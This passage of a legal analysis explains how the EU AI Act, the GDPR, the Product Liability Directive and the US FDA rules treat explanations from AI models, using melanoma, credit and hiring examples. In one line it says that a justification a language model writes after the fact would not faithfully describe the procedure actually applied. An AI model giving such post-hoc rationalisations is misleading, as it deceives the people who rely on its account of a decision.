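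As of December 2026, therefore, nobody has to comply with Articles 13, 14 or 26 yet. A hospital that already owns a model may be exempt for longer. The Act covers high-risk systems sold before the start date only if their design later changes significantly, according to the amended text reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

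The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some duties for medical devices and certain other products where product law already gives at least equal protection. It can limit duties including those in Articles 13 and 14, but not those in Article 26. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the limits, so the developer of a melanoma model cannot yet know exactly what it will have to do.

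### What the developer must tell the hospital

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and any foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous or less accurate.

The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". This most naturally means that developers must describe any explanations their system produces, but may still comply in other ways if it produces none. The aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a non-binding guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques as one way to help meet Article 13.

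A concept list would help a dermatologist interpret a diagnosis, but it could not replace the instructions, because it does not show how often the model is wrong. Article 13 does not explicitly require an accuracy figure for each concept. But if the screen displays "black dots: absent" as a finding, the melanoma model's known failure rate of one in five very likely counts as a limitation of performance, which the developer would have to disclose.

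### A duty to make people aware of automation bias

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this explicit mention.

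The clause on automation bias requires only awareness, so a warning on the screen might satisfy it without preventing many mistakes. The security analysts in Bono's trial knew that some of the agent's "safe" verdicts were wrong and still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. However, the article also requires oversight to be effective, and a regulator could read this as requiring evidence about users' behaviour. A developer who relied on a concept list would then have little evidence to offer, since the melanoma experiments showed no sign that explanations made clinicians better at catching the model's errors.

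A user who can reject the diagnosis can already override the output. Article 14 doesn't require that the user also be able to correct a concept such as "black dots" and rerun the predictor.

The article requires a second opinion only for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

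### What the hospital must do

Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, it must inform the developer and the authorities and stop using the system.

In the melanoma case, a lawyer could argue that a dermatologist who gets six minutes per patient, or three, does not have enough "support" from the hospital to check a list of concepts. The article does not mention time, so this is not an established rule.

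The hospital must also keep the system's automatic logs, as far as it controls them, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. The patient learned of her melanoma after a year, so if the hospital had kept the logs for only six months, the record of what the model displayed would be gone. She could argue that six months is too short for a disease that may take longer to come to light, and laws on medical records may require longer storage. Article 26 does not specify that the logs must include concept values.

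Finally, the organisation must tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This duty does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Under this article, at least, the hospital would not have to tell the patient that a model had assessed her mole.

### When a person can demand an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that made a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk system. The system must be listed in Annex III, but not under critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

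Medical devices therefore fall outside Article 86 unless their use also appears in Annex III. Emergency patient triage is listed there, so a patient whom a triage system put at the back of the queue might have a claim to an explanation, but the melanoma patient would not.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so the copy of *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A job applicant rejected in December 2026 could argue that her right already exists, and the employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The wording supports the applicant on the date, but the employer still has a serious argument.

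Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A concept list would probably give a job applicant only part of this. If a recruitment model lists "short work history" and "no management experience", those concepts may be among the main elements. But she is also entitled to know, and only the employer can tell her, whether a manager read her application, used the model's score to rank it, or rejected everyone below a threshold.

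### Military and research systems

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. It therefore does not cover the targeting tools and intelligence models discussed earlier. Under the Act, a commander has no right to instructions about a targeting model's weaknesses, and someone an intelligence agency wrongly identifies as a threat has no right to an explanation. Any duty to provide either must come from other rules, such as national law, the law of armed conflict or an agency's own standards.

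The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same satellite-image model to an army and a border police force, the Act can still apply to the police use. The exclusion does not cover a company's security operations centre either, but the centre's alert-sorting software is unlikely to be high-risk, so the practical result may be similar.

The Act also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A protein model that biologists use only to look for new motifs would qualify. The Act therefore does not require anyone to check whether a feature named "prophage" detects prophages, which leaves that work to journals, funders and other scientists. The exclusion would end if a hospital started using a research model to diagnose patients, because research would no longer be the sole purpose.

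A separate exclusion covers research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. It can therefore apply when a developer tests a melanoma model on stored images, but not when the developer tests it in a working clinic.

### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Solely automated decisions that use health data face stricter conditions. The GDPR does not require every algorithmic decision to be interpretable, although people sometimes claim it does.

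Article 15 gives people access to their personal data. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, it also gives them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges that led to each value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same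 rule over about a year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. However, the company can't refuse to explain its system by saying it is too complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

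If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

The judgment requires an explanation but not an interpretable model, so a lender may use an opaque network if it can truthfully explain how the network used the applicant's data. But the words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal matter as well as a technical one. A paragraph that a language model writes after the fact to justify a refusal would be unlikely to qualify, however clear it was.

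A concept list might qualify, depending on its details. Suppose a lender's bottleneck model infers "irregular income" from bank records and refuses a loan. If the model's value for that concept also carries information about the applicant's postcode, the list omits personal data that affected the result. Even without this leakage, "you would have been accepted without irregular income" describes a change to a concept value, whereas the Court referred to changes in personal data. "You would have been accepted if your salary had arrived every month" comes closer. No court appears to have ruled on a concept list, so these are interpretations of the judgment.

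### When is a decision "solely" automated?

An organisation can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by placing a person at the end of the process. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* by the law firm Arthur Cox.

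That makes over-reliance legally relevant. If a bank's staff almost always follow a score, the bank may owe applicants the same explanation as if no staff were involved. It is unsettled whether this reasoning extends to a doctor who almost always accepts a model's diagnosis, because *SCHUFA* concerned credit scores that one company supplied to another. Article 22 very probably doesn't apply when a dermatologist examines the mole and reaches her own conclusion.

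Even then, the melanoma patient may be able to use the general right of access. A stored value linked to her image, such as "black dots: absent", looks like personal data about her. If it is, she could request it without showing that the decision was automated. She would receive the value but not necessarily an explanation of it.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, interprets this as giving the GDPR priority. On that interpretation, an applicant rejected by a machine would rely on the GDPR, while an applicant rejected by a manager on a machine's advice would rely on Article 86.

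### Proving that a product was defective

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must implement it in national law by that date. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products, so the rules the patient can use could depend on when the hospital's model went on sale.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product. The patient would have to prove that the model was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. If her diagnosis was delayed, proving causation means showing that earlier treatment would have made a difference. If the model was defective, the dermatologist's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes the patient.

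Two sets of rules help claimants who cannot examine how a product works. First, a patient who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, but it can require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

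Second, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and states that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show this difficulty. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

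The directive does not require explanations, but a concept list could be used as evidence. A saved screen showing "black dots: absent" beside an image with visible dots would point to a specific failure, and the patient's lawyer could ask for the developer's test results on that concept. The same list might weaken her argument that the model is too complex for her to prove a defect. The developer could claim that anyone can see how the model counts warning signs, and she could reply that the fault lies in the encoder, which nobody can interpret. It is not yet clear how courts will treat partly interpretable models.

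Failing to meet mandatory safety requirements can also lead a court to presume that a product is defective, if those requirements were meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act apply to medical devices, a claimant could argue that inadequate instructions trigger this presumption.

### The American test for decision-support software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals, but not software for patients, from the rules on medical devices. To qualify, the software must display or analyse medical information and support or provide recommendations to a professional. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it.

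The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this test in its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The guidance recommends giving professionals a plain-language account of the software's purpose, its inputs, how its algorithm works and how the developer validated it, along with relevant information about the individual patient, such as missing data. The revised version is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate.

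A concept list could give a doctor much of what she needs to check a recommendation from software that reads patient records. Suppose a model recommends a blood thinner and lists "irregular heartbeat", "previous stroke" and "normal kidney function". The doctor can look up each one in the record and judge whether they justify the drug. But the list alone would probably fall short of the FDA's recommendations, because it doesn't show how the developer tested the model or which information was missing. She also needs time to check the record, which is why the FDA treats software for urgent decisions more cautiously.

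The melanoma model does not qualify for the exemption, however clear and faithful its explanation is. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors. Software of this kind is therefore a medical device, and the developer will usually need the FDA's permission to sell it.

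The statute gives no reason for this exclusion. One plausible reason is that a doctor reviewing a recommendation based on records can check facts that other people or tests established, whereas the model itself infers the concepts in an image explanation from the pixels. The distinction is imperfect, since a dermatologist can look for a grey pattern herself and an entry in a patient's record may be wrong.
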